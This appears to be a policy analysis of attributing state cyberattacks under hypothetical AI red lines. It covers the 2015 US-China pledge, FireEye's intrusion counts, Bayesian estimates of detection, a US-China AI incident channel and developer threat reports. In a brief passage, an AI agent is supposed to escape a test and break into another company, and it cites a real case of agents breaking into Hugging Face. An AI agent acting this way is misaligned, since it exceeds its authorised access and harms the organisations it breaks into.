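*Stateless Attribution* (Davis and colleagues, 2017), a study that Microsoft commissioned from RAND, an American policy research organization, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Experts from universities, research institutes and technology companies would investigate major attacks, review one another's work, and publish their findings with their evidence and methods. The researchers left governments out because they thought state involvement would damage the consortium's credibility.

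This would address the complaint that the accuser is judging its own case. It would also exclude the agencies most likely to know who gave an order, so the consortium could often describe an attack and identify a known group but would struggle to connect that group to a government. Eichensehr doubts the case for any single central body and prefers that many governments, companies and researchers make attributions that others can compare. A central body's mistake would be harder to correct, and its authority would attract political pressure.

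AI creates another difficulty for RAND's design because the technology companies in the consortium would include AI developers, whose logs would sometimes be the main evidence. Anthropic, for example, couldn't credibly help judge the accuracy of its own account of its product. Developers should therefore give evidence but take no part in the decision.

Experience with chemical weapons gives some idea of what an independent finding can achieve. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to let its staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, over the objections of Russia and others. In 2020 the investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the report, but the following year members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. The penalty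 was mild, but the investigators gave other countries a basis for acting that didn't depend on trusting American intelligence.

Chemical weapons investigators in Syria had soil samples, munition fragments and witnesses, and the use of sarin itself pointed to a government. A cyber body would usually have less evidence. It would also need members willing to vote against China or the United States, both of which can retaliate far more effectively than Syria could. An independent body is still worth having for the other parties to an agreement, as long as nobody expects the accused state to accept its findings.

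### Letting a third party read the logs

A narrower reform would address the main objection to developers' evidence, which is that outsiders can't see it. A developer could give its logs to a small panel of experts, who would answer a few factual questions and keep the logs confidential. Both sides would have agreed on the experts before any dispute arose, perhaps by each striking names from a list.

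For this to be convincing, the panel would have to rule out fabrication. When a developer detects an operation, it could immediately publish a cryptographic hash of the relevant logs, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of them. The panel could later recalculate the hash to confirm that the logs hadn't changed since. This wouldn't show that the logs were genuine to begin with, so the panel should also get network records directly from the victims and compare the two. If Claude sent a command to a ministry's server at 2:14 a.m., the server should have a record of receiving it. A developer would find it very hard to invent logs that matched the records of 30 organizations in several countries.

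In the Claude case, a panel could have settled several open questions within weeks, such as how often operators overruled the model and whether Claude's activity paused at lunchtime. It could have done less to settle the attribution to China. The logs contain clues to the operators' identity, but the overlap with earlier Chinese groups depends on data from other companies and governments, which the panel would have had to request separately. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the panel would have had no logs to examine.

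Developers could fairly object that the logs may contain stolen documents, innocent customers' data and details of how the company detects misuse. To address this, the panel could work on the company's premises and take away only its conclusions. A guilty government might refuse to cooperate or dismiss the result, so the panel should be able to proceed with only the developer and the victims. I expect an innocent government would be the most eager to use the panel, since it now has no good way to show that an accusation against it is wrong.

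### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China now have an official arrangement for discussing AI incidents. The Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI after the May 2026 summit. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

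The public descriptions don't define an incident. Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) described the American proposal as covering AI incidents that could affect national security, which might include almost any serious cyberattack. A report in 星島日報, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), gave runaway AI agents as an example of the risks the two sides had in mind. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* use different terms. The White House wrote of "SI incidents," after Trump's preferred name, "super intelligence," while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House considered the new name agreed. If American officials come to reserve that name for the most advanced models,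 the two governments could disagree about whether an attack with a small open-weight model counts as an incident.

Bessent has given the most informative description of the channel. According to EconoTimes, he said each government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The channel is therefore a way for governments to report their own accidents, with no obvious place for accusations against the other side.

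The warning channel could be very useful for accidents. Suppose an American developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers and might well blame the NSA. A warning that arrived before they found the intrusion would be good evidence that nobody ordered it, because a spy agency wouldn't normally report its own operation. A warning sent after China complained would be much less convincing. Governments could still abuse the channel by passing off a failed attack as an accident, so a warning should come with a promise to preserve the test records and let someone examine them.

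The channel is poorly suited to the Claude campaign because the model was American and the suspected operators were Chinese. If Washington had reported the incident to Beijing, it would have been giving notice about an American product while accusing the recipient. Beijing could reasonably have replied by asking for the logs. Even so, a private message, unlike Anthropic's public report, would have let the Chinese government investigate or quietly stop the operation without first committing itself to a denial.

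The governments also have to decide who will staff the channel. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recall that the United States sent mostly technical experts to AI talks in Geneva in 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. A channel meant to prevent a technical failure from looking like an attack needs people on both sides who can read a log. The talks' closeness to trade policy may also be a problem. Bessent runs the Treasury, and China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Salt Typhoon sanctions show that trade interests can hinder a cyber complaint. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the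 two militaries are to have a separate arrangement for crisis communications, which might be a better place to raise a disruptive attack.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the dialogue could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious. They want experts to exchange testing methods without bargaining, and to leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust. They are probably right about what the governments would accept in the near future. But the governments already have to decide which incidents to report through the channel, and they can't do that without describing some conduct as serious. A short list of reportable incidents, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's or utility's network without permission, would commit neither side to a prohibition and could later serve as a first draft of one.

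### What the November talks produced

The next AI exchange was due in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command. As of November 17, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange, and it is unclear whether one took place apart from the summit.

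Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions." The second, narrower version would probably exclude most cyber operations.

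China's account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions, cyber operations or the incident channel. Both governments evidently support human control in some form, but only the American side has described a military commitment, so citing it against China later would be risky. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open.

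In the same interview, Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He identified the models' origin without saying who used them, though his remark could easily be mistaken for an attribution.

The talks appear to have left the incident channel no better defined than before. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Even without agreeing on any red line, they could make the channel usable by deciding what a first notice must contain: the time of the incident, the model involved, the systems it reached, whether it has stopped, and the name of an engineer to call.

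## Judging compliance over time: the 2015 US-China cyber pledge

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their countries' companies. The agreement had no inspectors. For the next three years, security companies and American agencies judged China's compliance by attributing intrusions. The pledge is the closest real test of whether attribution can verify compliance with a behavioral red line, although it didn't concern AI.

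### What the presidents promised

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the pledge in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or ..." The two sides also agreed to set up a hotline and to hold high-level talks twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Nobody had the job of deciding whether a government had broken the main promise, and the text set no standard of proof.

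An accuser therefore had to show that hackers stole business information, that the Chinese government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies compete. Purpose was the hardest to prove, because stealing a jet engine design was a breach if it was meant for a manufacturer but not if it was meant for the air force, and the intrusion would look the same either way. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, gives navigation technology as an example of data with both military and commercial value. It concludes that such espionage is hard to classify without seeing how the thief uses the data.

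The word "knowingly" created a second gap. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from an Australian policy institute, suggests that it may have encouraged China to make its operations easier to deny. A government that hires contractors and asks few questions can claim that it didn't know what they were doing.

### An accusation within four weeks

On October 19, 2015, CrowdStrike announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies since the pledge. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reports that the attribution relied partly on the attackers' servers and software. CrowdStrike inferred from the victims' industries that the hackers were after trade secrets, which it argued were the main thing such companies had to offer. China's foreign ministry replied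 that the government opposed all hacking and theft of commercial secrets.

CrowdStrike said in a post, quoted at length in Carr's *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (2015), that it had blocked the attackers before they could take customers' data. That left it with no stolen files from which to infer the attackers' purpose. emptywheel's *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof* (2015), a post on a national security blog, pointed out that spies also have reasons to enter technology companies. China had hacked Google to watch dissidents, and the United States had hacked Huawei. Proving that a drug formula was stolen for commercial use might take years, until a Chinese copy of the drug appeared, and even the copy wouldn't show that the formula came from an intrusion.

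The timing was weak evidence too. The first attempt came on September 26, the day after the announcement, and an order to stop could easily take longer than that to reach every unit and contractor. CrowdStrike also found that the hackers were still using their usual methods and servers. They might have done so because they had received no new orders or because they expected no penalty. FireEye, which was watching some of the same groups, told Menn that it was "premature" to call the activity economic espionage.

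American intelligence agencies were cautious for much longer. *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (Schneier, 2016) quotes their February 2016 threat assessment, in which they noted that private experts had not verified state sponsorship or commercial use of stolen data. In January 2017, more than 15 months after the pledge, Clapper, Lettre and Rogers told the Senate in *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (2017) that Chinese activity continued at reduced levels. They still reported no confirmation that anyone had used the stolen data for commercial gain.

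### FireEye's count

FireEye tried to measure the overall trend by reviewing the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests, over nearly three and a half years from early 2013. It drew on its investigations at breached organizations and on data from its customers' networks, and counted a compromise only when a group had entered a network from outside. It reported 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere.

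FireEye published the monthly figures only as a graph, and readers have taken different values from it. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 compromises in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak in September 2013 and reports that the count had fallen to 10 by the beginning of September 2015. If the count fell from about 70 to 10 before the pledge and from 10 to about 5 afterwards, more than 90 percent of the decline came before the pledge. The count also halved after the pledge, but a change that small in absolute terms could easily be chance.

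The graph presumably counts each compromise in every month it was active, because at 60 or more new break-ins a month, the total would have passed 262 within five months. If so, the count would fall just as much when a victim removed an old intruder as when a group stopped attacking. The latest months are also the least reliable, because investigators often discover an intrusion long after it begins. emptywheel noted in 2016 that FireEye's numbers might rise as companies called it in to deal with older attacks. Any such correction would mostly affect the period after the pledge, which is the period that matters for judging compliance.

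Still, FireEye had little reason to invent a decline. It sold protection against these hackers, and when it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

The hacking continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It described ten examples, counting four semiconductor firms as one. It did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them. The intruders stole passwords, installed backdoors, or packed up files as if to remove them. Even the best public data on compliance therefore contained no confirmed theft of a trade secret after the pledge, let alone a confirmed commercial purpose.

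People drew different conclusions from these figures. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that a senior American official wasn't ready to say so. FireEye itself considered the pledge only one event in a longer series of changes. Chua's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017), used FireEye's data and other counts to argue that China had made a genuine effort to comply and that the pledge had sped up the decline.

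### The allegations of 2018

The Office of the US Trade Representative alleged a violation in the spring of 2018, two and a half years after the pledge, in a report that became the basis for tariffs on Chinese goods. The Strategist observed that most of the thefts detailed in the report had happened before the pledge. In July the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's adherence, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). The two agencies therefore took different positions on the same pledge, and the one that alleged a breach was building a case for tariffs.

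In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that he thought China was violating the agreement. Bing's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* reports that he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that the question was "not black and white." C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him saying that China's behavior had eroded over the past year. Later that month the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. These statements can all be true if hacking fell steeply and then partly rebounded. But the agreement banned a type of theft outright, so Joyce could consider China in breach even though it was hacking less than before.

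The most formal accusation came on December 20, 2018, almost 39 months after the pledge. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* announced the indictment of Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleged members of the group APT10. They worked for a company in Tianjin and, according to prosecutors, acted in association with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. From about 2014, the group broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, and used that access to reach the providers' clients in at least 12 countries.

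On the same day, American officials expressed different degrees of confidence that China had breached the pledge. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said the alleged activity "violates the commitment." Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, wrote that the United States "is concerned that this activity violates" it. Britain also accused China of going against its commitments, including a similar promise to the British government, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

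The case linked the hacking to a state convincingly but offered weak evidence of the hackers' purpose. The charges were conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, none of which required prosecutors to prove that a Chinese company benefited. Rosenstein inferred the purpose from the victims, many of which worked in industries that China planned to develop under "Made in China 2025". The plan covers ten advanced industries, so a spy collecting military technology would hit many of the same companies. APT10 also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which would interest an intelligence service far more than a manufacturer. The department's summary of the indictment also doesn't separate thefts before September 2015 from those after it.

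An earlier case had the opposite strengths. In November 2017 prosecutors announced charges against three people at Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. Segal and Laskai quote the charge in *A New Old Threat* that the three acted for "commercial advantage and private financial gain," and The Strategist adds that the stolen Trimble technology had no military use. Outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors didn't allege that the Chinese government was behind the hacking. Neither indictment alone contained good public evidence for every element of a breach.

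In November 2018 China's foreign ministry said that the American accusations lacked a factual basis. After the December indictment it accused Washington of "fabricating facts out of thin air," according to Zhou (2018), in *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says*. It said that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, and called American hacking of foreign governments and companies an open secret.

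### Why the hacking declined

Five explanations for the decline have serious support. Each makes a somewhat different prediction about which intrusions should have become rarer.

| Explanation | Important dates | What should have become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| China complied with the pledge | September 2015 | Theft for companies, but not spying on governments |
| The military reorganized | New cyber force created in December 2015 | Hacking by army units, but not by the Ministry of State Security |
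| Xi's anti-corruption campaign reached army hackers | Campaign under way by early 2013 | Theft that army units carried out on the side for paying clients |
| China feared exposure and sanctions | Indictment of five army officers in May 2014; sanctions threat in 2015 | Hacking of American companies that investigators could trace |
| The hackers became quieter | No clear date | Only the intrusions that investigators could see |

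Compliance could explain why the numbers stayed low, but not why they began to fall in mid-2014, before the pledge. The military reorganization also came too late if it is dated from the creation of the new force, but the army may have started reassigning people earlier. Fear of exposure fits the date best, since the decline began around the time the United States charged the five officers. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, when Washington was threatening sanctions, and thought China might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment.

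The anti-corruption campaign fits the period less precisely than the other explanations, but only it accounts for the possibility that some army hackers were selling their services. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired the defendants' unit to build a secret database of corporate information. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was living up to the agreement because it wanted to modernize its army and reduce corruption. On this view, Beijing received diplomatic credit for giving up a practice it already wanted to end.

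Evidence from other countries doesn't settle which explanation is right. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a Kaspersky finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Hackers might well have turned to Russia because they feared American sanctions, but they might also have done so while complying with the pledge, which protected only trade secrets, or because the army had ordered its units to concentrate on military targets.

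APT10's campaign against service providers is the best evidence that some of the decline was not real. It began in about 2014, just as FireEye's count started to fall. Once inside a provider, the group could use administrators' stolen passwords to enter clients' networks, where its activity would look much like routine maintenance. One break-in could replace dozens, so a count of visible break-ins could fall while the theft continued. This doesn't show how many other groups made a similar change, and FireEye found no coordinated shift in methods among those it followed.

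The same data fit all these explanations because FireEye's count depended on two unknowns, the number of intrusions and the share of them the company found. A 90 percent fall could mean that hackers carried out a tenth as many intrusions, or that they carried out half as many and each was only a fifth as likely to be found. The count also mixed army units with other hackers, and commercial theft with ordinary spying. Separate monthly figures for intrusions at companies and at government agencies would have helped, because compliance should have reduced only the theft of business secrets. Separate figures for army groups and Ministry of State Security groups would have helped to test whether the reorganization explained the fall. Some of these figures would have been uncertain, but FireEye could have published its best estimates.

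The decline probably had several causes. American pressure and Xi's wish for tighter control seem to have started it, and the pledge gave Beijing a reason to keep the visible numbers low for a while. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the later return of commercial hacking. Either China had always intended to continue with more skilled hackers, or it saw less reason to keep the pledge as the trade dispute grew. Both explanations also fit much the same evidence.

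### What attribution achieved

Attribution did detect a real decline in visible hacking, and FireEye found it within nine months of the pledge. The pledge also gave the United States and Britain a text to cite when they accused China, which they had lacked in 2013. Jason Healey of Columbia University argued that the decline was welcome whatever its cause, because more selective spying was less likely to escalate.

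But the accusations didn't restore compliance. Both governments reaffirmed the pledge in their regular talks in October 2017, and a little over a year later the United States accused China of breaking it. The charges against Zhu and Zhang were never likely to reach trial, so no court was going to test the evidence. In 2026 CrowdStrike reported that China-linked groups still targeted technology companies more than any other industry, and that one group's password-guessing campaign had affected more than 340 organizations in the United States. Some of that may be spying that the pledge allowed, but 11 years after the pledge, investigators still have to guess at the purpose.

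### How an AI red line would differ

To show a breach of an AI red line, an accuser would have to prove the AI's role, which the 2015 pledge didn't require. Drafters could compensate by leaving out commercial purpose and anything else that depends on what the attacker does later. Under a ban on AI-run attacks that interrupt public services, for example, the accuser would still have to prove the AI's role, but the victim could document the outage the same day. Breaches of a ban on AI-run theft for commercial gain would be the hardest to prove, because the accuser would have to show both the AI's role and how the stolen data was used.

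The use of AI would also make a trend harder to interpret. If reports of AI-run attacks by Chinese groups fell by half in the year after an agreement, the groups might have gone back to hacking by hand, which would count as compliance under most versions of the rule. But they might instead have moved from commercial services to open-weight models on their own machines, which would only hide the breach.

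AI developers would be a new source of evidence on both questions. In 2015 nobody outside China could see what the hackers wanted a stolen design for. A request in a developer's logs to summarize stolen engineering files for a named manufacturer would be direct evidence of commercial purpose. A developer could also check whether accounts linked to a known group changed their behavior after the agreement took effect. But developers close the accounts they catch, so a decline in logged activity might reflect their own enforcement rather than a government's restraint. Developers would therefore need to report how many accounts they closed and whether their detection methods had changed.

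AI has also made operations much faster than this kind of monitoring. Vapor Panda's agents targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days, though CrowdStrike confirmed few break-ins. FireEye counted 262 compromises by 72 groups over more than three years. One campaign could now add more to a monthly count than a year of ordinary activity, and it could start and end between talks held twice a year. Detection can sometimes keep up, as CrowdStrike's did with Vapor Panda. The slow step in 2018 was getting a government to decide that the evidence amounted to a breach, and faster AI won't shorten that.

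The parties could shorten it by agreeing in advance on a start date, a method of counting and a deadline for answering an accusation. They should also count attacks for at least a year before the agreement takes effect, and keep separate figures for conduct that the red line doesn't cover. FireEye could show in 2016 that the decline had come before the pledge, but only because its records went back to early 2013.

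## Calculating how much an attribution, or its absence, proves

FireEye's count after the 2015 pledge was hard to interpret because nobody knew what share of Chinese intrusions the company found. A single threat report, or a year without one, is hard to interpret for the same reason. How much either should change an observer's mind depends on how many breaches go unreported and how often innocent states are accused. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these figures.

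### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain state is breaching a red line this year. If it is, the chance that someone will notice the breach and correctly attribute it (the detection probability) is 40 percent. If it isn't, there is a 5 percent chance that someone will wrongly accuse it, perhaps because of a false flag.

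It helps to imagine 1,000 states in this position. Of the 300 in breach, reports name 120. Of the 700 that comply, reports wrongly name 35. Reports therefore name 155 states in all, and 120 of them, or about 77 percent, are guilty. An observer who sees a report should raise the estimate from 30 percent to 77 percent. Written as a formula:

Probability of breach after a report = (0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

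In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 300 are in breach of a red line. Over a year, reports name 40 percent of the guilty states and 5 percent of the innocent ones, so a report is eight times as likely for a guilty state. Of the 845 states that no report names, 180 are in breach. After a year without a report on a state, an observer should therefore lower the estimated probability that it is in breach only from 30 percent to about 21 percent. The absence of a report is weak evidence because it is common in both groups, at 60 percent of guilty states and 95 percent of innocent ones.

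| Starting estimate | Detection probability | Chance of a false attribution | Estimate after a report | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% |
| 30% | 40% | 1% | 94% | 21% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 3% |

Reducing false attributions makes a report more convincing but hardly changes how much the absence of a report proves. Investigators would have to catch about 88 percent of breaches for the absence of a report to lower the estimated probability of a breach from 30 percent to 5 percent. The last row also helps explain why the same report can persuade one government and not another. A government that starts out trusting the accused state can accept the report's error rates and still reasonably think the state is probably innocent.

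The second row shows what might happen if attackers moved to open-weight models on their own machines. A report would raise the estimate only to about 46 percent, and silence would leave it almost unchanged at 29 percent. The 46 percent assumes that false attributions stay as common as before. If analysts instead published fewer attributions overall, so that false ones also fell by three quarters, a report would be as convincing as it was originally. The result therefore depends on whether analysts lower their standards when evidence is scarce.

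A second report would raise the probability from 77 percent to about 96 percent, but only if it had the same error rates and came from separate evidence.

### Ten operations

A state that breaches a red line will often do so more than once, which gives investigators more opportunities to attribute a breach to it. If each of ten operations has an independent 10 percent chance of being attributed, the chance that none is attributed is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one attribution is about 65 percent.

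This assumes that the operations are independent, so that failing to attribute one doesn't make investigators more likely to fail on the next. But a group tends to reuse its servers, models and habits. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a group's methods hide everything it does, and that otherwise investigators have a 20 percent chance of attributing each operation. The average chance per operation is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one attribution falls to about 45 percent. If investigators would attribute either all ten operations or none, that chance is only 10 percent.

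False accusations also accumulate. If a complying state faces ten occasions a year on which investigators might blame it for someone else's operation, and the chance of blame is 5 percent each time, it has a 40 percent chance of at least one false accusation that year. With these figures, learning of at least one report would raise the observer's estimate only from 30 percent to 41 percent. A treaty body that counted accusations without examining each one would soon suspect complying states as well.

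### What the 832 accounts reveal

No developer appears to have published a measured detection probability, and the true figure may well be below 40 percent. A correct attribution reaches the parties only if the operators leave traces that somebody monitors, the monitor notices them, analysts link them to the right state, and someone discloses the finding. Even if each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the overall chance is about 41 percent.

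Some of the most detailed public data come from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account did, extracted 13,873 observations of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact.

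These data aren't enough to calculate a detection probability. The researchers selected accounts they had enough detail about, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) confirms that the 832 are a subset of the accounts the company banned. Neither document gives the total. Even the total would leave out misuse of Claude that Anthropic missed and all misuse of other models. The researchers also anonymized the data and gave no breakdown by state, so readers can't tell how many of the accounts belonged to spies. They largely treat each account as one actor, although GTG-1002 alone used many accounts.

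Most of the activity would probably not breach a narrow red line. Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network after a break-in. An observer who treated every banned account as a possible breach would greatly overestimate how often breaches occur.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could in principle explain the whole increase. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at finding riskier accounts, and no better at finding low-risk ones, the share would have risen this much without any change in how people misused Claude. The researchers also report that users increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already entered. This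 makes a real change more plausible, but better detection could have affected that finding too. They conclude that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, which may well be true, but a selected sample with no totals can't establish it.

How long a developer keeps its records also matters. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for queries to its Fable model to detect misuse. If the company deletes unflagged queries after that, a victim who discovers an intrusion six months later may find that the best evidence of the AI's role is gone.

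Developers could estimate their detection probability by hiring testers to run mock operations against consenting targets, without warning the monitoring staff, and counting how many the staff found. They could also compare their findings with those of security companies. Suppose security companies, working only from victims' networks, found 50 operations that used a developer's model, and the developer had already noticed 20 of them. That would suggest a detection probability of about 40 percent. The estimate would be too high if both the developer and the security companies mostly caught careless attackers, which is likely.

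### Who publishes, and about whom

The best-known threat reports by AI developers all come from American companies. No Chinese developer appears to publish a comparable series, though one might report misuse privately to its government. Chinese security companies publish attributions but, like Western ones, they seldom see an attacker's prompts.

The detection probability therefore differs from state to state. When a Chinese group uses Claude, it exposes its work to a foreign company that has commercial and political reasons to publish. An American agency can run an American model on its own closed network, and a developer with government contracts would have strong reasons to keep quiet about anything it saw. If the chance of attributing an American breach were only 5 percent, the same as the chance of a false accusation, neither a report nor silence should change an observer's estimate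 of whether a breach had occurred. A list with 20 Chinese operations and no American ones would be weak evidence that the United States was complying.

Developers also select which cases to publish. An unusual operation by a well-known adversary makes a better report than another routine one, and a company may hold back a case that embarrasses an important customer. Each quarter, developers could publish how many state links they suspected and how many cases they withheld, alongside counts of closed accounts. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a drop in published cases meant that a developer had found fewer cases or had withheld more of them.

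### When it pays to blame

A victim that knows who attacked it may still keep quiet. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modeled this decision as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame, meaning that a public accusation would hurt it, or not vulnerable. The victim is either knowledgeable, meaning that it can tell which kind of attacker it faces, or not. A victim that isn't knowledgeable has to weigh these payoffs:

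| Victim's choice | If the attacker is vulnerable | If the attacker is not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Gains g | Loses C |
| Stay silent | Loses n | Loses n |

In this calculation, g is the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is its loss from an accusation that achieves nothing, such as looking weak or provoking retaliation, and n is its loss from inaction, such as public anger. If v is the victim's estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, the victim should blame the attacker when v is greater than (C − n) ÷ (g + C). With invented values of g = 2, C = 4 and n = 1, that threshold is 50 percent. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold drops to about 17 percent, and the victim would accuse on much weaker grounds although its evidence hadn't changed.

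A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, but blames an invulnerable one only if staying silent would be worse than making the accusation. Tolerating an attack can therefore be rational. Edwards and colleagues apply this to Syria, which did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond.

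In Edwards and colleagues' model, an attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame always attacks, however good the victim's attribution is. They conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution and does better to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss from blame. But attribution can deter a state that is vulnerable to blame. Such an attacker holds back once it thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable exceeds G ÷ l, where G is its gain from the attack and l is its loss from blame. If the loss is four times the gain, any chance above 25 percent is enough.

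The model covers one attacker and one round, and counts future consequences as part of the payoffs. It leaves out deliberate false accusations and treats identifying the attacker and knowing whether blame would hurt it as the same thing. These are large simplifications, but the main lesson, that a victim's silence can be a calculated choice, still applies to a red-line agreement. An agreement could change the incentives by fixing a penalty in advance, which would make more states vulnerable to blame, and by requiring victims to report, which would make an accusation look less like a hostile choice.

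Edwards and colleagues also warn about states being unequally able to attribute attacks. A state that can't attribute them, and doubts that its rival is vulnerable to blame, may decide it has little to lose by attacking first. They suggest that peace would be more stable if both sides got better at attribution. If so, the United States might benefit from helping China investigate intrusions well, although US intelligence agencies would object.

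### When better detection weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) added several possible attackers and the chance of blaming the wrong one. In its model, a defender receives an imperfect signal about whether an attack occurred and who did it, then decides whether to retaliate. The defender can raise a false alarm when nobody attacked, fail to detect a real attack, or misidentify the attacker.

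The attackers affect one another even if they never cooperate. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation and attack more often too.

Better detection can make matters worse, as in the paper's example of Iran defending against possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then improves its detection and misses none, but the newly detected attacks look like Saudi ones.

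| Attacker | Chance that Iran misses the attack | Chance that it looks Israeli | Chance that it looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

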